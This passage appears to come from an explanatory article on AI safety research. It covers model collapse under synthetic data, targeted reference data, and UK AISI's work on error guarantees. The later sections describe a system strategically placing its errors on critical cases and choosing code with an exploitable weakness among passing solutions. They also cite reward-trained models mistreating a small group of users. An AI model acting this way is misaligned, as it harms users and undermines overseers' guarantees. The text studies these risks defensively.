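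With 10% synthetic data, the run that started with a preference for airplanes and the one that started with a preference for cats both stayed close to an even mix. With only synthetic data, the airplane run went from about 10% airplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds, and the cat run moved towards cats. The results broadly support the prediction, but they don't test the theorem's condition, because the 10% share is about a billion times the limit it sets. They are also weak evidence about changing preferences. The simulated users wanted only airplanes or only cats from the start, so fixed preferences would have produced much the same concentration.

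Wei and colleagues also study which reference data to collect when some kinds cost more than others. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. A balanced reference set cost 41,000 units and missed the target when it was half of the training data. At 80% of the data, it met the target but cost 65,600 units. A specially chosen set met the target for 44,043 units and was a third of the data.

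The method works because the reference set guarantees each targeted class a minimum share of the training data. If frogs are 24% of a reference set that makes up a third of the training data, they are at least 8% of the total, whatever users select. But four classes at 24% take up 96% of the reference set, and the cheapest way to fill the remaining 4% is with airplanes or cars, so birds, cats, deer and dogs get essentially no reference data. Targeting labels this way saves money because it protects only the features that developers have listed.

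### Errors in the cases that matter most

Even an accurate model with a stable user base may not be safe enough if it makes errors in the wrong cases. UK AISI's alignment team raises this objection to the kind of guarantee it hopes to prove. Guarantees in learning theory typically state that a system will succeed in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, and they treat the failures as random. The worst case for safety is a capable system that can strategically control which cases it fails on.

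A guaranteed error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 errors in a million answers. If ten of those answers are critical and errors fall at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is about 1%. If the system can choose where to fail, all ten can be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Training can also concentrate errors without any planning by the system. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, training for reward was enough to make models mistreat a small group of users while serving the others well.

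Feedback through users adds to the problem because the guarantee applies only to the original mix of questions. If a model leads people to ask the questions it fails on, and those questions become 100 times more common, its error rate could rise from 0.1% to 10%.

A developer could try to make $\varepsilon$ so small that no errors are likely. In the textbook setting, the earlier filter needed 370 labels for an error rate of 5%, but it would need about 18,500 for 1 in 1,000 and 18.5 million for 1 in a million. Continuing to train during deployment can keep the average error low as the questions change. But AISI notes that this gives only an average-case bound, so individual errors can still occur. It asks whether similar training could apply to candidate actions before the system takes any of them.

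Another reply is to avoid relying on any single output, and UK AISI suggests averaging over many. If a model answers a question wrongly in 1 of 1,000 independent attempts, a majority vote over five attempts is wrong about once in 100 million times. This works only against errors that vary between attempts. If the model always fails on the same critical question, all five answers will be wrong.

When a task has many acceptable solutions, a system can cause harm through which one it picks. Suppose 1,000 programs pass a developer's tests, and one of them contains a weakness an attacker could later use. A system that selects for the weakness can pick that program every time, while a random choice would pick it one time in 1,000. UK AISI calls the search for a suitably random method "unexploitable search" and proposes testing training methods that reward varied output. Making a model choose evenly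 among solutions that nobody has listed is an open problem.

People who judge a system's answers can also be wrong in ways that the system exploits. In a discussion of the agenda, the team suggests assuming that human judges are wrong on some unknown share $\varepsilon$ of questions, and checking whether any choice of those questions could reverse the final answer. If the answer depends on a vote of 1,000 judgements with a clear majority, one wrong judgement doesn't change it. If it depends on a chain of 1,000 judgements that must all be right, one wrong judgement is enough to overturn it, and the system should report that it is uncertain. With this approach, developers don't have to assume that errors are random, but they still have to justify the limit they assume on the number of errors.

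In its remaining two suggestions, AISI accepts that some errors will happen. A system could abstain when it is unsure, but developers would then get fewer labels on the difficult cases it most needs to learn from. Developers could also restrict what the system can do, so that even a deliberately placed error causes limited harm. AISI lists both as open problems, including how to bound the largest harm that a system's mistakes could cause.
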